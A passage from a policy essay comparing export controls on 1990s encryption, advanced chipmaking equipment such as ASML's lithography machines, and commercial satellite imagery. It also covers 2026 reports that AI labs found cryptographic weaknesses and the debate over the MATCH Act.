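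*Junger v. Daley* is the appeals ruling that still stands. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on the website for his course on computers and the law. A trial judge ruled against him in 1998, reasoning that source code is mainly functional. In April 2000 the Sixth Circuit reversed, holding that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange information and ideas. However, the court said that the government could still regulate what code does and that national security could justify some limits. It sent the case back for reconsideration under the new rules without striking them down. *Junger* therefore gives programmers a constitutional argument against export licensing, but they could still lose. Neither case decided whether numbers such as model weights count as speech.

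### What the controls achieved

Most accounts conclude that the controls failed, and their main evidence is counts of foreign encryption products. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson et al., 1999) reported in June 1999 that 35 countries outside the United States produced 805 encryption products, 149 more than a survey had found in December 1997. At least 167 of the 805 used algorithms that the researchers classed as strong, a category that excluded DES. Britain made the most products, followed by Germany and Canada.

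The researchers, most of them at George Washington University, started from the earlier survey's database. They posted appeals for information on specialist mailing lists, searched trade magazines and buyers' guides, and found most of the new products through web searches. This method is good for showing that a product exists, but it doesn't show how many people used it or whether it was secure. Americans for Computer Privacy, which campaigned against the controls, paid for part of the work, and two of the five authors worked for a security software company. The count is easy to check because the report lists every product, but the claim that foreign products were on average as good as American ones is a matter of judgment.

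The National Research Council's 1996 committee looked at brochures for foreign products and found many of the products badly designed. One British program accepted keys a single character long. The committee didn't think American security products were better on average, but it pointed out that most people don't shop for encryption and instead use whatever is in their browser or office software. American companies dominated that market. More than half of the world's information technology sales came from the United States, and very few foreign companies sold general-purpose software with encryption built in. For these reasons the committee concluded that the controls had a "nontrivial impact" on the use of cryptography worldwide.

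Senior intelligence officials told the committee that they expected to lose access to foreign communications in the long run and wanted to delay that loss. Judged by that aim, the controls could have succeeded even though 805 foreign products existed. Their success depends on how many people would have had strong encryption sooner without them.

Major powers would have gained little, since they used their own codes, which were practically unbreakable. For them, *e* in the earlier calculation, the share of targets that a control excludes, was close to zero. It was probably much higher for small companies, poorer governments and individuals who used software without modifying it. A criminal who knew about PGP could download it, but most people never downloaded it.

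The controls affected Americans too, although they could legally use any encryption. Netscape offered a 128-bit version in shops but limited its download to 40 bits because foreigners could download it too. Far more Americans used the download. Microsoft shipped a version of Windows NT with a 40-bit module worldwide, and American customers who wanted stronger encryption had to replace the module themselves. The Federal Bureau of Investigation told the committee that export controls may have slowed the sale of encryption inside the United States. Anthropic faced the same problem as Netscape in June 2026 and responded more severely, by cutting everyone off.

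The controls may not have caused all of this delay. Few Americans used any encryption in the mid-1990s, even though strong products were on sale, so people may not have cared much about it. Browsers with 128-bit keys became standard soon after January 2000, but encrypted pages passed half of all page loads in Firefox only in early 2017. If export rules had been the main obstacle to using encryption, use should have risen much faster once they were relaxed. The rules seem to have strongly affected the length of keys in mass-market software, but had less effect on how often people encrypted anything. They probably delayed longer keys by no more than eight years, from the 1992 agreement to the 2000 rules.

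No public evidence shows how much intelligence the NSA gained in those years. The cost to companies is nearly as uncertain. Estimates of the affected market ranged from a few hundred million dollars a year to many tens of billions, and the committee couldn't narrow the range to within a factor of 100. Brokat, a German company, clearly benefited by offering banks stronger encryption than they could get in American browsers. Hoffman and colleagues quote a 1998 advisory report that put Brokat's share of the European internet banking market at half. Encryption brought in a tenth or less of Brokat's revenue, so the controls had cost American companies sales of much more than encryption.

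Another harm from the export rules came to light fifteen years after they were relaxed. The 1992 rules had also set a 512-bit limit on the public keys that programs used to exchange secret keys. Public keys have to be longer than secret ones because attackers can use mathematical shortcuts on them, and 512 bits was weak. Many servers still supported this "export" encryption long after anyone needed it. In March 2015 researchers from INRIA, Microsoft and elsewhere disclosed an attack called FREAK. An attacker between a browser and a website could alter the browser's opening message to request export encryption. The server would reply with a 512-bit key, which many browsers accepted because of a flaw. The attacker could break such a key in less than half a day with about $100 of rented computing power, and many servers used the same key for long periods. The NSA's public website and more than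 a third of web servers with trusted certificates were vulnerable.

Two months later another team disclosed Logjam, a similar attack on the method that Diffie and Hellman had invented. It worked even on browsers without the FREAK flaw. Most of the vulnerable servers shared a single 512-bit number, so after a single week of computing, the researchers could break each connection to those servers in about a minute. They could attack about 7% of the million most popular sites that offered encryption. These figures count vulnerable sites and don't show how many were actually attacked. Companies could have switched off the old modes years earlier, but the modes existed only because of the export rules, and officials in the 1990s had no way to withdraw them.

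### December 2026

The NSA's interest in unpublished research returned to the news on December 3, 2026, when the New York Times reported that the agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. AI models had by then begun to find weaknesses in codes. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, wrote that the agency had made the request some weeks earlier and wanted any further work confined to a small team that would coordinate with it. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, wrote that the companies had not broken the encryption in general use but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. Intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work. It was unclear whether all the companies had paused.

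The evidence for the request comes from unnamed sources. On December 8 the NSA disputed the reports, saying it wasn't slowing AI, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI after reports it asked labs* (Barrett, 2026).

In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses did not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, designed to withstand quantum computers, and the companies saw no immediate threat to the public. They had told the government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They had also restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods. They did not mention a request or announce a pause. In July, by contrast, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with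 Claude* (2026) openly described two new attacks, one on a proposed signature scheme and one on a weakened form of a common cipher. Neither attack threatened any system in use.

As in 1980, the government appears to have relied on cooperation, and Davida's worry about voluntary schemes applies again. Diffie and Hellman needed only an idea and a journal to publish it, and the NSA could do little once they had both. The government's position is now stronger in one respect, because the 2026 findings came from unreleased models that a few American companies ran under their own control. Those companies also said they were adding safeguards to stop their commercial and internal models from helping to develop new attacks.

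That advantage lasts only until someone else finds the same weaknesses. The companies noted that labs outside America are also doing research, and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate work won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Even so, a short delay could be more useful to the public than the delays of the 1990s, which left people with weak encryption. A delay now would give them time to replace encryption that is about to become weak. Anthropic and OpenAI planned to move their own systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027. Other organisations may take much longer, since many still had the export modes of 1992 switched on in 2015.

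## The case of chipmaking equipment

The machines that print patterns on advanced computer chips can't be rebuilt from a printed book, as an American encryption program could be in the 1990s by anyone with a scanner. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced ones, and the United States and the Netherlands have kept those out of China since 2019. Together with Japan, they have since restricted many older models too. Chinese firms have kept improving their chips with the equipment they could get, so people who agree on the facts disagree about how well the controls have worked.

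### How a lithography machine works

A chip is a stack of patterned layers built on a silicon disc called a wafer. To make a layer, a factory coats the wafer with a light-sensitive film and puts it in a lithography machine, which projects a shrunken image of the pattern onto the film. Chemicals wash away part of the film, and other machines etch the silicon underneath or deposit material on it. An advanced chip needs dozens of these rounds, and each pattern must line up with the one below it to within a few nanometres (millionths of a millimetre).

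Finer patterns generally need light of a shorter wavelength. The narrowest line that a machine can print in a dense pattern is roughly

width = *k* × wavelength ÷ aperture,

where the aperture measures how wide a cone of light the optics can gather, and *k* depends on the factory's process and seldom falls much below 0.3. The best deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light of 193 nanometres. They reach an aperture of 1.35 by keeping a film of water between the lens and the wafer, which is why engineers call them immersion machines. With *k* at 0.3, they can print lines 43 nanometres wide. Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light of 13.5 nanometres with an aperture of 0.33, which gives 12 nanometres.

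A factory without EUV can still make finer lines through multiple patterning, which builds up one layer in several passes. Each pass takes time and can go wrong. As a hypothetical example, suppose ten layers need very fine patterns and every pass ruins 1% of the chips. Then 90% of the chips survive with one EUV pass per layer, but only 67% survive with four DUV passes. DUV machines can therefore produce some very advanced chips, but fewer of them and at a higher cost.

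EUV light is extremely hard to produce and direct. ASML's machine fires a laser at about 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second, turning each into a hot plasma that gives off the light. Air and glass absorb EUV light, so it has to travel through a vacuum and bounce off mirrors, which the German company Zeiss polishes to sub-nanometre accuracy.

American research helped create this Dutch monopoly. In 1997 Intel and other chip companies formed a consortium to fund EUV work at three US national laboratories. The US government let ASML take part, but not its Japanese rivals, on the understanding that ASML would buy American parts. Nikon and Canon later gave up on EUV. ASML says it spent more than €6 billion on the technology over 17 years. Chipmakers began to use EUV machines in volume only around 2019. ASML sold 48 EUV and 279 DUV systems in 2025, according to ABC News' *Dutch minister heads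 to Washington in last-ditch bid to halt ban* (2026).

### American reach over a Dutch company

ASML builds the light source for its EUV machines in San Diego, at a company it bought in 2013, so American export law applies directly to that part. American law can also apply to the finished machine, because it normally covers a foreign-made product if controlled American parts make up more than 25% of its value. Reuters reported in January 2020 that the Commerce Department had audited ASML's EUV machine in the hope of blocking a sale to China, but had found the American share too small.

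Washington has ways around that limit. The "foreign direct product rule" covers certain goods made abroad with American technology or software, or in a plant whose main equipment was made with such technology, even if the goods contain no American parts. The Commerce Department can also lower the 25% threshold, and in October 2023 it did so, to zero, for some lithography machines bound for advanced Chinese factories. American rules also apply to US citizens and residents wherever they work, including at ASML.

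A bill before Congress, the U.S. House's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), would extend U.S. controls to foreign-made items with any controlled American content. It would also cover foreign-made items that contain chips presumably designed or produced with American technology, software or equipment. Since chip designers nearly everywhere use American software, the second provision could apply to almost any machine with modern electronics.

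### From CoCom to the Wassenaar Arrangement

During the Cold War, the United States rarely needed to stretch its law like this, because its allies had agreed to common controls. From 1949, the allies coordinated these controls through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which met in Paris. Its members kept shared lists of goods to withhold from the Soviet bloc, and any member could veto an exception.

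Each government still had to enforce the lists itself, and some did it badly. In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company, sold the Soviet Union large milling machines that could shape quieter submarine propellers, after telling Japanese officials that they were simpler models. A Norwegian state company, Kongsberg, supplied the computer controls. The American government learned of the sales only after an employee of a trading firm involved in the deal informed CoCom. Congress then barred the two companies' offending units from the American market for three years.

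CoCom closed in 1994, after the Soviet bloc had collapsed. The Wassenaar Arrangement replaced it in 1996 and now has 42 members, including Russia. Members agree on lists of sensitive goods, but each decides for itself whether to license a sale. Any member can block a change to the lists, which made the arrangement nearly useless for new restrictions after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. The United States has had to negotiate separately with the Netherlands and Japan over chipmaking equipment.

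### The controls of 2019 to 2024

EUV machines were already on the Wassenaar list, so the Dutch government could stop a sale without passing a new rule. In 2018 it gave ASML a licence to ship one to a Chinese customer, which press reports identified as SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker. According to Reuters, American officials then lobbied the Dutch for months and raised the matter with Prime Minister Mark Rutte's delegation at the White House in July 2019. The licence had expired by then, the government did not renew it, and ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China.

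On October 7, 2022, the United States went much further, restricting equipment for Chinese factories that made advanced memory chips or logic chips of the 16- or 14-nanometre generation or better. It also barred US persons from supporting production at those factories without a licence. ASML told its American staff to stop serving all customers in China while it worked out what the rules meant, but its Dutch engineers could continue, and the company could still ship most DUV machines from the Netherlands.

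The allies followed in stages. Japan began requiring export licences for 23 kinds of equipment in July 2023, and the Netherlands did the same for the more advanced immersion machines that September. The Dutch rules left out two somewhat older ASML models, which the United States covered in October 2023 by lowering its threshold for American content. The Dutch government took over their licensing in September 2024. By then China had had nearly two years to buy them since the original American rules.

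### The MATCH Act

Some members of Congress think these gaps remain too wide. According to Senator Ricketts's office (2026), allied companies still supply China with important tools and servicing that American companies may not sell. In April 2026 Ricketts, a Republican, and Andy Kim, a Democrat, introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act in the Senate, and a similar bill went to the House.

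Under the House committee's text, American agencies would list "key chokepoint" equipment and the Chinese factories that make advanced chips. They would have to consider how to determine whether China already makes comparable equipment in high volume, a question similar to the test for foreign availability. American diplomats would ask allied governments to adopt matching controls. If an ally did not, the Commerce Department would have to impose American controls on that country's companies and send their chief executives is-informed letters. The department could lift the controls if the ally later complied.

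On December 8, 2026, the House and Senate released drafts of the annual defence bill, both of which included the MATCH Act. *Jetten says Europe must decide ‘our own economic future’ on MATCH Act* (Stan, 2026) reports that allies would have 150 days to match American controls on advanced equipment, compared with 240 days in the committee's version. The rules would expire after five years. Foreign-owned factories in China would be exempt, including the existing plants of the South Korean companies Samsung and SK, according to *美 국방수권법안에 반도체 3법… 삼성·SK 기존 중국공장 예외* (Busan Ilbo, 2026). As of December 9, the bill was not law, but the House could vote on it that week.

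The Dutch trade minister flew to Washington to lobby against the act, which Prime Minister Rob Jetten called "extremely ill-advised". The European Union's trade commissioner said that allies should agree on export restrictions through consultation, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026). Their objection is mainly about who decides the restrictions. The Netherlands already restricts ASML's best machines, but under the act it would lose control over ASML's exports if it adopted a looser rule than Washington's.

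The act would also bind American presidents. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* points out that no future administration could relax the controls on its own. Congress might want this because the Commerce Department recently relaxed its policy on AI chips. In January 2026 it began to consider licences for China to buy the H200, a powerful AI chip from the American company Nvidia, instead of presuming refusal. Another measure in the defence bill would require the department to refuse licences for the most powerful AI chips.

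### Control after delivery

A lithography machine needs spare parts, software, adjustments and visits from engineers who know it well, whereas an infrared camera can work for years without help from its maker. ASML earned €3.289 billion, or 28% of its sales, from servicing and upgrading installed machines in the third quarter of 2026, according to JRJ's *ASML三季度净销售额创单季新高，部分客户就2029至2030年设备采购表达意向* (2026).

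This dependence gives governments some control over machines already delivered, because they can require a licence for a replacement part, a software update or an engineer's visit. Dutch controls cover some software and technology for the listed machines. Bloomberg reported in August 2024 that the Dutch government planned not to renew some of ASML's licences to service machines and supply parts in China. But the sponsors of the MATCH Act were still complaining in 2026 about servicing by companies in allied countries.

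ChinaTalk regards the act's servicing clause as critical. Under the committee's text, companies would need a licence to service any covered item at a listed factory. The clause is broader than a ban on new sales because it also covers machines that Chinese factories bought legally before the rules existed. It would probably take effect gradually, since a factory could use stored parts, take parts from idle machines, or hire engineers trained at ASML. As those options dwindled, the machines would stop more often and print less accurately.

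The closest test so far of withdrawing support involved equipment other than lithography machines. After the rules of October 2022, American toolmakers withdrew their staff from YMTC, a Chinese producer of memory chips. In early 2025 TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart, found that YMTC was selling chips with more layers of memory cells than in 2022, so losing the American engineers had evidently not stopped it from improving. But YMTC's chips depend more on etching deep holes than on printing very fine lines, so a maker of advanced processors might suffer more from losing lithography support.

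A supplier could in principle also switch a machine off remotely. In May 2024 Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed sources, that ASML had told Dutch officials it could disable the EUV machines in Taiwan if China invaded. ASML has not publicly explained how this would work, and no government is known to have ordered such a shutdown. The report also concerned EUV machines, and China has none from ASML. There is firmer evidence that an occupied factory would soon stop working. Mark Liu, then chairman of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, said in 2022 that an invader could not operate the company's factories because they depended on constant contact with suppliers and customers abroad.

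Remote control is even weaker for the chips themselves. Nvidia has developed software that can show which country some of its newest chips are in, but the company says it cannot disable them (Tang and Tran, 2026, *A Changing Export Control Landscape*).

Control over servicing thus lets a state partly withdraw access to the equipment, though much more slowly than Anthropic could with Fable 5. The supplier also sees less of how its product is used. An ASML engineer can see that a machine is running and how well, but may not know whose chips it is printing or what they are for.

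### What China bought and what it built

Chinese companies responded to the controls by buying what they still could. ASML's reports show how quickly China's share of its machine sales rose.

| Year | China's share of ASML's machine sales |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 14% |
| 2023 | 29% |
| 2024 | 41% |
| 2025 | 33% |

The quarterly figures suggest stockpiling. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 8% in the first quarter of 2023 to 46% in the third, when the Dutch licensing rules took effect, and reached 49% in early 2024. ASML said it had been too busy to fill many earlier Chinese orders and caught up when customers elsewhere postponed theirs. Stockpiling and this backlog probably both contributed. Many of the machines also went to factories that make ordinary chips for cars and appliances, so the figures overstate how much equipment China bought for advanced chips.

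ASML expects China to account for about a fifth of its total sales in 2026. Although this is a sharp fall in China's share, ASML's total sales are forecast to reach €44–45 billion, so a fifth would be about €9 billion, compared with the €2.9 billion Chinese customers spent in 2022. When ASML raised its forecast in July 2026, it said the additional Chinese demand came mainly from domestic makers of logic chips (Ning, 2026, *ASML预计2026年中国市场净销售额占比约20%*).

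SMIC used DUV machines to get past the generation where the American rules were meant to stop it. TechInsights found a 7-nanometre SMIC chip in a bitcoin-mining computer in July 2022, before the October rules, and a better version in a Huawei phone in September 2023. In December 2025 it found that SMIC had made the processor in another Huawei phone with a process close to the 5-nanometre generation, though less dense than TSMC's. Generation names like "7-nanometre" are marketing labels and don't correspond to any measurement on the chip. TechInsights' findings are strong evidence that SMIC could make the chips, because anyone can buy the phones and repeat the analysis. But a teardown can't show how many chips SMIC had to throw away.

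The evidence on SMIC's costs and output is fairly weak and mostly unfavourable to the company. The Financial Times, citing unnamed sources, reported in February 2024 that SMIC's advanced chips cost 40–50% more than TSMC's and that its yield of usable chips was less than a third of TSMC's. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, though he was defending his agency's controls and had reason to choose a low figure. Tang and Tran cite higher estimates for 2026, but these still put Chinese production of advanced AI chips at less than half of the nearly one million H200s that China might be allowed to import. Chinese companies can also rent foreign chips through the cloud, so domestic production is a poor measure of the computing power available to them.

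China has also been trying to replace ASML's machines. The Financial Times reported in September 2025 that SMIC was testing a Chinese immersion DUV machine. Three months later Reuters reported that a laboratory in Shenzhen had completed a prototype EUV machine in early 2025, with help from former ASML engineers and parts from older ASML equipment. The prototype produced EUV light but had not made a working chip. The government wanted working chips by 2028, while people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. Either date may be too early, since ASML built its first EUV prototype in 2001 and took nearly two decades to reach commercial chip production. A Chinese team could be faster because it knows which design works.

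In October 2026 ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said that Chinese lithography companies had made no significant progress and lacked motivation, according to Caixin's *光刻机巨头ASML三季度营收创新高 开始接洽2030年订单* (2026). The same week its chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, warned that the MATCH Act would speed up China's development of competing technology, as Zhang reported in *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (2026). Both statements could be true if Chinese factories see little reason to use worse domestic machines while they can still buy ASML's. Both also serve ASML's interests, since it wants to reassure investors about competition and dissuade Congress from imposing a ban.

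### Years of lead or faster substitution

Supporters argue that the controls gave the United States and its allies a lead of several years. Comparing SMIC with TSMC gives a rough estimate of its length.

| Chip generation | TSMC begins volume production | SMIC | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16/14 nm | 2015 | 2019, volume production | 4 years |
| 7 nm | 2018 | 2022, first found in a product | 4 years |
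| 5 nm class | 2020 | 2025, first found in a product | 5 years |

By this measure SMIC was about four years behind before the controls could have had much effect, and about five years behind in 2025. That is an additional delay of only about a year, but the table records first appearances, and the controls probably had more effect on how many chips SMIC could make and at what price. TSMC had also begun production two generations further on by the end of 2025, and multiple patterning with DUV becomes less practical with each generation.

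A fair estimate of the delay would compare SMIC's actual progress with the progress it would have made with EUV. With EUV, SMIC might have caught up, since it had ordered a machine by 2018 and had experienced managers from TSMC and Samsung. It might also have fallen further behind. GlobalFoundries, an American chipmaker with full access to EUV, abandoned 7-nanometre chips in 2018 because they cost too much to develop, though Chinese subsidies make it less likely that SMIC would have done the same. The refusal of EUV probably delayed SMIC by more than the one extra year in the table, but this is a judgment, and nobody can say how much more.

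The critics' claim that controls sped up substitution should be judged against how hard China would have worked on its own equipment if it could have kept buying ASML's. The effort began well before the controls. China set up a national chip investment fund in 2014 and made self-sufficiency in chips a goal of its industrial plan in 2015, so American policy does not explain all its later spending. Still, the controls gave Chinese factories a commercial reason to try domestic tools that they had previously avoided. Reuters reported in December 2025 that the government was requiring chipmakers to buy at least half of the equipment for new capacity from Chinese suppliers.

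The sale of H200 chips is a partial test of whether looser controls would slow this effort. Tang and Tran found no sign of a slowdown by February 2026. Beijing was approving imports selectively and, according to press reports, making some buyers purchase Chinese chips as well. This is evidence against the hope that renewed sales would restore China's dependence. It is weaker evidence about what would have happened without the earlier controls, because by 2026 Chinese officials had already learned that Washington might cut them off.

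Whether the controls have succeeded also depends on their aim. Tang and Tran note that the US government has never settled whether it wants to cap China's capability, slow its progress or merely influence how it develops. SMIC's 5-nanometre-class chip means the controls failed if they were meant to cap Chinese technology at 14 nanometres, but the low output matters more if they were meant to slow China down.

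The case for delay is much stronger for EUV than for DUV. China's wait for an equivalent to EUV, *m* in the earlier formula, has already exceeded 80 months, counting from mid-2019, and would pass 100 even if China met its 2028 target. Closed AI models lead open-weight ones by far less. China owns hundreds of DUV machines and is testing domestically made ones. A ban on new sales would leave the machines China already has running, so in its first years the MATCH Act's effect on advanced chips would depend heavily on how strictly officials refused licences to service them.

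## The case of satellite imagery

Satellite imagery is the closest historical case to a hosted AI model, because the company keeps the satellite and its customers receive only image files. Customers order pictures of a place or search an archive of old ones. The company has a record of who ordered what and can close an account at any time. ASML, by contrast, can refuse to repair a machine it has sold but can't take it back. American satellite operators also need a government licence, and since the 1990s the government has had the power to make them stop supplying images. It has never formally used that power, apparently because it has found easier ways to get what it wanted.

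### What a licence can restrict

The sharpness of an image depends on how much ground each pixel covers. In the 1980s the American Landsat satellites took images with 30-metre pixels, so a football pitch filled about eight pixels. With one-metre pixels the pitch fills about 7,000, and an analyst can count the aircraft at an airbase. With 30-centimetre pixels it fills about 80,000.

Only spy satellites took images at one-metre resolution when Congress passed the Land Remote Sensing Policy Act in 1992. No private imaging satellites existed at the time, according to *Licensing of Private Remote Sensing Space Systems* (2020), published by the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA). The act requires a Commerce Department licence for any private satellite that photographs the Earth, if its operator is American or runs it from American soil. NOAA, which is part of the department,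 issues the licences.

In March 1994 President Clinton signed a directive, PDD-23, that opened the way for American companies to sell much sharper satellite images abroad. Russia was already selling images with two-metre pixels, and the administration wanted American companies to lead the market. In return, each operator had to keep a record of a year's instructions to its satellites and let the government inspect it. Under a power that became known as shutter control, the government could also limit what an operator collected or sold whenever the secretary of defence or the secretary of state decided that national security or foreign policy required it.

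Licences could restrict operators in other ways. Until 2014 American companies could not sell images with pixels smaller than 50 centimetres. The Code of Federal Regulations (2017) allowed the government to limit certain images to itself and recipients it approved. Breaking Defense, a trade publication, published a licence condition for satellites that often return to the same spot. For places on a government list, an operator that wanted to exceed a set imaging rate had to give the times two days ahead. It could then take images for at most 25 minutes in an hour, during no more than three hours in two days.

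### Shutter control and the ways around it

The current rules, set out in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Licensing of Private Remote Sensing Space Systems* (2020), call a shutter-control order a "limited-operations directive". The secretary of defence or the secretary of state must personally decide to impose one. The Commerce Department must then notify the operators at once, even if its own secretary disagrees. The restriction should cover the smallest area and last for the shortest period necessary, and officials have to consider milder measures, such as delaying images or lowering their resolution. Operators subject to these orders must be ready to comply at any time, and must have strong encryption they can switch on and a contact person officials can reach.

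The government has never formally issued such an order, according to *Blind Spots* (2026), an article in the Columbia Journalism Review. An order would invite a lawsuit over press freedom and bind only companies under American jurisdiction.

Congress itself imposed one restriction, the Kyl-Bingaman amendment of 1996, which forbids American operators to sell images of Israel that are sharper than those available from other commercial sources. NOAA set the limit at two metres and in practice applied it to the Palestinian territories as well. By 2012 the European company Airbus was selling images of the same area with 50-centimetre pixels, but NOAA kept the two-metre limit after a review in 2018. It lowered the limit to 40 centimetres only in 2020, after two archaeologists at Oxford had documented what foreign companies were selling. For about eight years, the limit held back American companies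 without hiding much from anyone willing to buy from Airbus. A test based on foreign availability, like the one in this law, works only if officials keep checking what foreign companies sell. The limit had more effect on people who relied on free maps. In May 2021 the BBC reported that Google's images of Gaza were still blurry.

In 2001 the government restricted access to satellite images by buying them instead of issuing an order. Two years earlier, the American company Space Imaging had launched Ikonos, the first commercial satellite to take images at one-metre resolution. When the United States began bombing Afghanistan that October, a Pentagon mapping agency bought exclusive rights to all Ikonos images of the country. It paid about $1.9 million for the first 30 days, renewed the deal once and let it lapse in early December. Critics called this "checkbook shutter control". The deal required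 no order that a newspaper could challenge in court, and it was cheap because no other commercial satellite could then supply images this detailed. The government could hardly repeat it now that hundreds of imaging satellites are in orbit, many of them foreign.

In March 2025, after President Trump paused American aid and intelligence for Ukraine, the government suspended Ukrainian accounts on Global Enhanced GEOINT Delivery, a programme through which it shares commercial satellite images it has bought. The satellite company Maxar confirmed the suspension on March 7. The government was withholding its own purchases, so this suspension did not involve the licensing rules either. The United States agreed to resume intelligence sharing on March 11, and Ukraine regained access soon afterwards.

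The brief suspension cut off one country's users without interrupting anyone else's service. Anthropic could not do the same with foreign users in June 2026. The suspension also alarmed other governments. CJR reports that companies such as Maxar, since renamed Vantor, then saw more interest from countries that wanted their own satellites. Some of that business has gone to American companies. In May 2026 the Californian operator Planet Labs launched the first of several satellites for the Swedish armed forces under a contract worth about $100 million, according to Alta Grove's *Planet reports 42% increase in Q1 revenue* (2026). Sweden will depend less on shared images, but any satellite that an American company operates still needs an American licence.

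### Matching the foreign competition

American companies had complained for years that resolution limits helped their foreign rivals, and in 2014 the government let them sell images with pixels as small as 25 centimetres. By 2020 the case for limits had weakened further. NOAA counted 25 American licences and about 29 foreign systems in 2006, and estimated that foreign operators had since launched or planned more than 250 others. It conceded that its restrictions had arguably driven some operators to set up abroad. American companies could not sell images finer than 50 centimetres from radar satellites, which work at night and through cloud, while some foreign competitors sold them at 24 centimetres.

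NOAA didn't think it could solve this by loosening the limit each time a foreign company surpassed it. An American company that has to wait for a rival can at best match it, and by then the rival may offer sharper images. The rules of May 2020 therefore start from what buyers can already get elsewhere.

| Tier | Who else supplies similar images | Shutter control | Further temporary conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
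| 1 | Foreign or other unlicensed sources | No | No |
| 2 | Only other American licensees | Yes | No |
| 3 | Nobody | Yes | Possible, normally for one to three years |

Tier 1 operators are exempt from shutter control because comparable images are available from foreign sources. In Tier 3, the temporary conditions give the armed forces time to adapt, for instance by hiding equipment, before foreign satellites can see it too. The space policy analyst Brian Weeden told Breaking Defense (2020) that the new system would "force the national security community to adapt their operations". The rules dropped most limits on resolution and barred the government from adding conditions after issuing a licence, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Releases New Regulations to Support U.S. Leadership*. In August 2023 NOAA lifted 39 of the temporary conditions imposed under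 the new system, and the American company Umbra began to offer radar images at 16-centimetre resolution.

NOAA's licensing rule is close to the incremental-risk test that Hoefer describes for AI models. Officials can apply such a test more easily to satellites because pixel size and the number of visits a day are simple to compare. However, NOAA compares images as a buyer would, without assessing whether the foreign ones pose the same danger.

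The rule has a weakness in wartime, when images that foreign companies normally sell may become unavailable. In May 2024 Ukraine announced an agreement with unnamed satellite companies to limit images of its territory. Even if a foreign source disappears, a satellite that NOAA has placed in Tier 1 stays there and remains exempt from shutter control.

### The withholding of 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026, and Iran struck back at Israel and at American bases in the Gulf. Many news organisations followed the war using images from Planet Labs, a company whose more than 200 satellites photograph most of the world's land every day. On March 6 Planet began delaying new images of the Gulf states and Iraq by four days. Within a week it had lengthened the delay to 14 days and added the whole of Iran. On April 4 it told customers it would withhold images of the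 region indefinitely, starting with those taken on March 9. Shakil (2026), in *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war images*, reported for Reuters that the company was complying with a request it said the US government had made to all providers of satellite images. According to Planet's email, quoted in The Jerusalem Post, the request was to act "voluntarily".

Vantor, however, told Reuters that the government had not contacted it, and that it was applying controls it had long reserved the right to use in wartime. The controls limited who could order or buy images of places where American and allied forces were operating. The Pentagon declined to comment. Planet's email is good evidence that Planet received a request, but the claim that every provider did is in doubt.

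A request may have been the government's only option, because officials had no power to order Planet to stop if NOAA had put its satellites in Tier 1. If the satellites were in a higher tier, officials could have issued an order, but only for the smallest area and shortest period necessary. Those limits do not apply to a request. Planet's hold had no end date, and the restrictions extended to Gaza and southern Lebanon, according to the Ukrainian outlet Militarnyi's *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026), which summarises a New York Times opinion article by the analyst Ollie Ballinger and the journalist Zach Toombs. People use images of these two areas to assess harm to civilians, as Euronews' *Washington kérésére műholdképeket tartanak vissza a közel-keleti háborúról* (2026) notes.

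Planet had commercial reasons to agree. Ballinger points out that the US government is these companies' largest customer. In the quarter that Planet reported in June, defence and intelligence customers, some of them foreign, accounted for $94.2 million of its revenue of about $127 million.

Most of those customers seem to have lost nothing. Planet's chief executive, Will Marshall, told investors on June 4 that critics had misunderstood the hold. He said core customers still got images of the region "straight away" and the company was mainly trying to prevent publication that could endanger military operations. Planet supplied news organisations case by case. Those who lost their regular supply were therefore mostly journalists and researchers.

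The restrictions eased slowly. In July SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026) reported that Planet was restoring its Middle East imagery. On October 6 Apollo Mapping's *Update On Global Security Zones & Data Delivery Options* announced that the areas for which the image reseller could not deliver detailed images had shrunk significantly. Those areas had included parts of Europe and North America. By late November Planet had restored only part of its Middle East service, according to Militarnyi. Meanwhile, the House Intelligence Committee had asked the Pentagon and the director of national intelligence for a new plan to regulate satellite companies that work with the government.

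### Press freedom and military secrecy

The early images had embarrassed the US government. Journalists used them to show damage at American bases and to investigate a missile strike on a girls' school in Minab, Iran, which killed about 175 people, most of them children. The Pentagon at first disputed that the United States was responsible. GIJN's *Satellite Companies Restrict Journalists’ Access to Images from the Iran War* (2026) cites numerous news organisations as reporting that a US military investigation later concluded that it was. Benjamin Strick, an open-source investigator, told CJR that independent images matter most in the first one to three days after a strike, while people still dispute what happened.

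An American court would probably treat an order barring a newspaper from printing a picture as a prior restraint. Under shutter control, the order goes to the satellite company instead, so the newspaper never receives the picture. CJR considers such orders largely insulated from a First Amendment challenge, though the courts have had no formal order to test. A voluntary request is probably even harder to challenge. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024) the Supreme Court held that officials may not coerce private companies in order to suppress speech they dislike, so a newspaper would have to show that Planet had no real choice.

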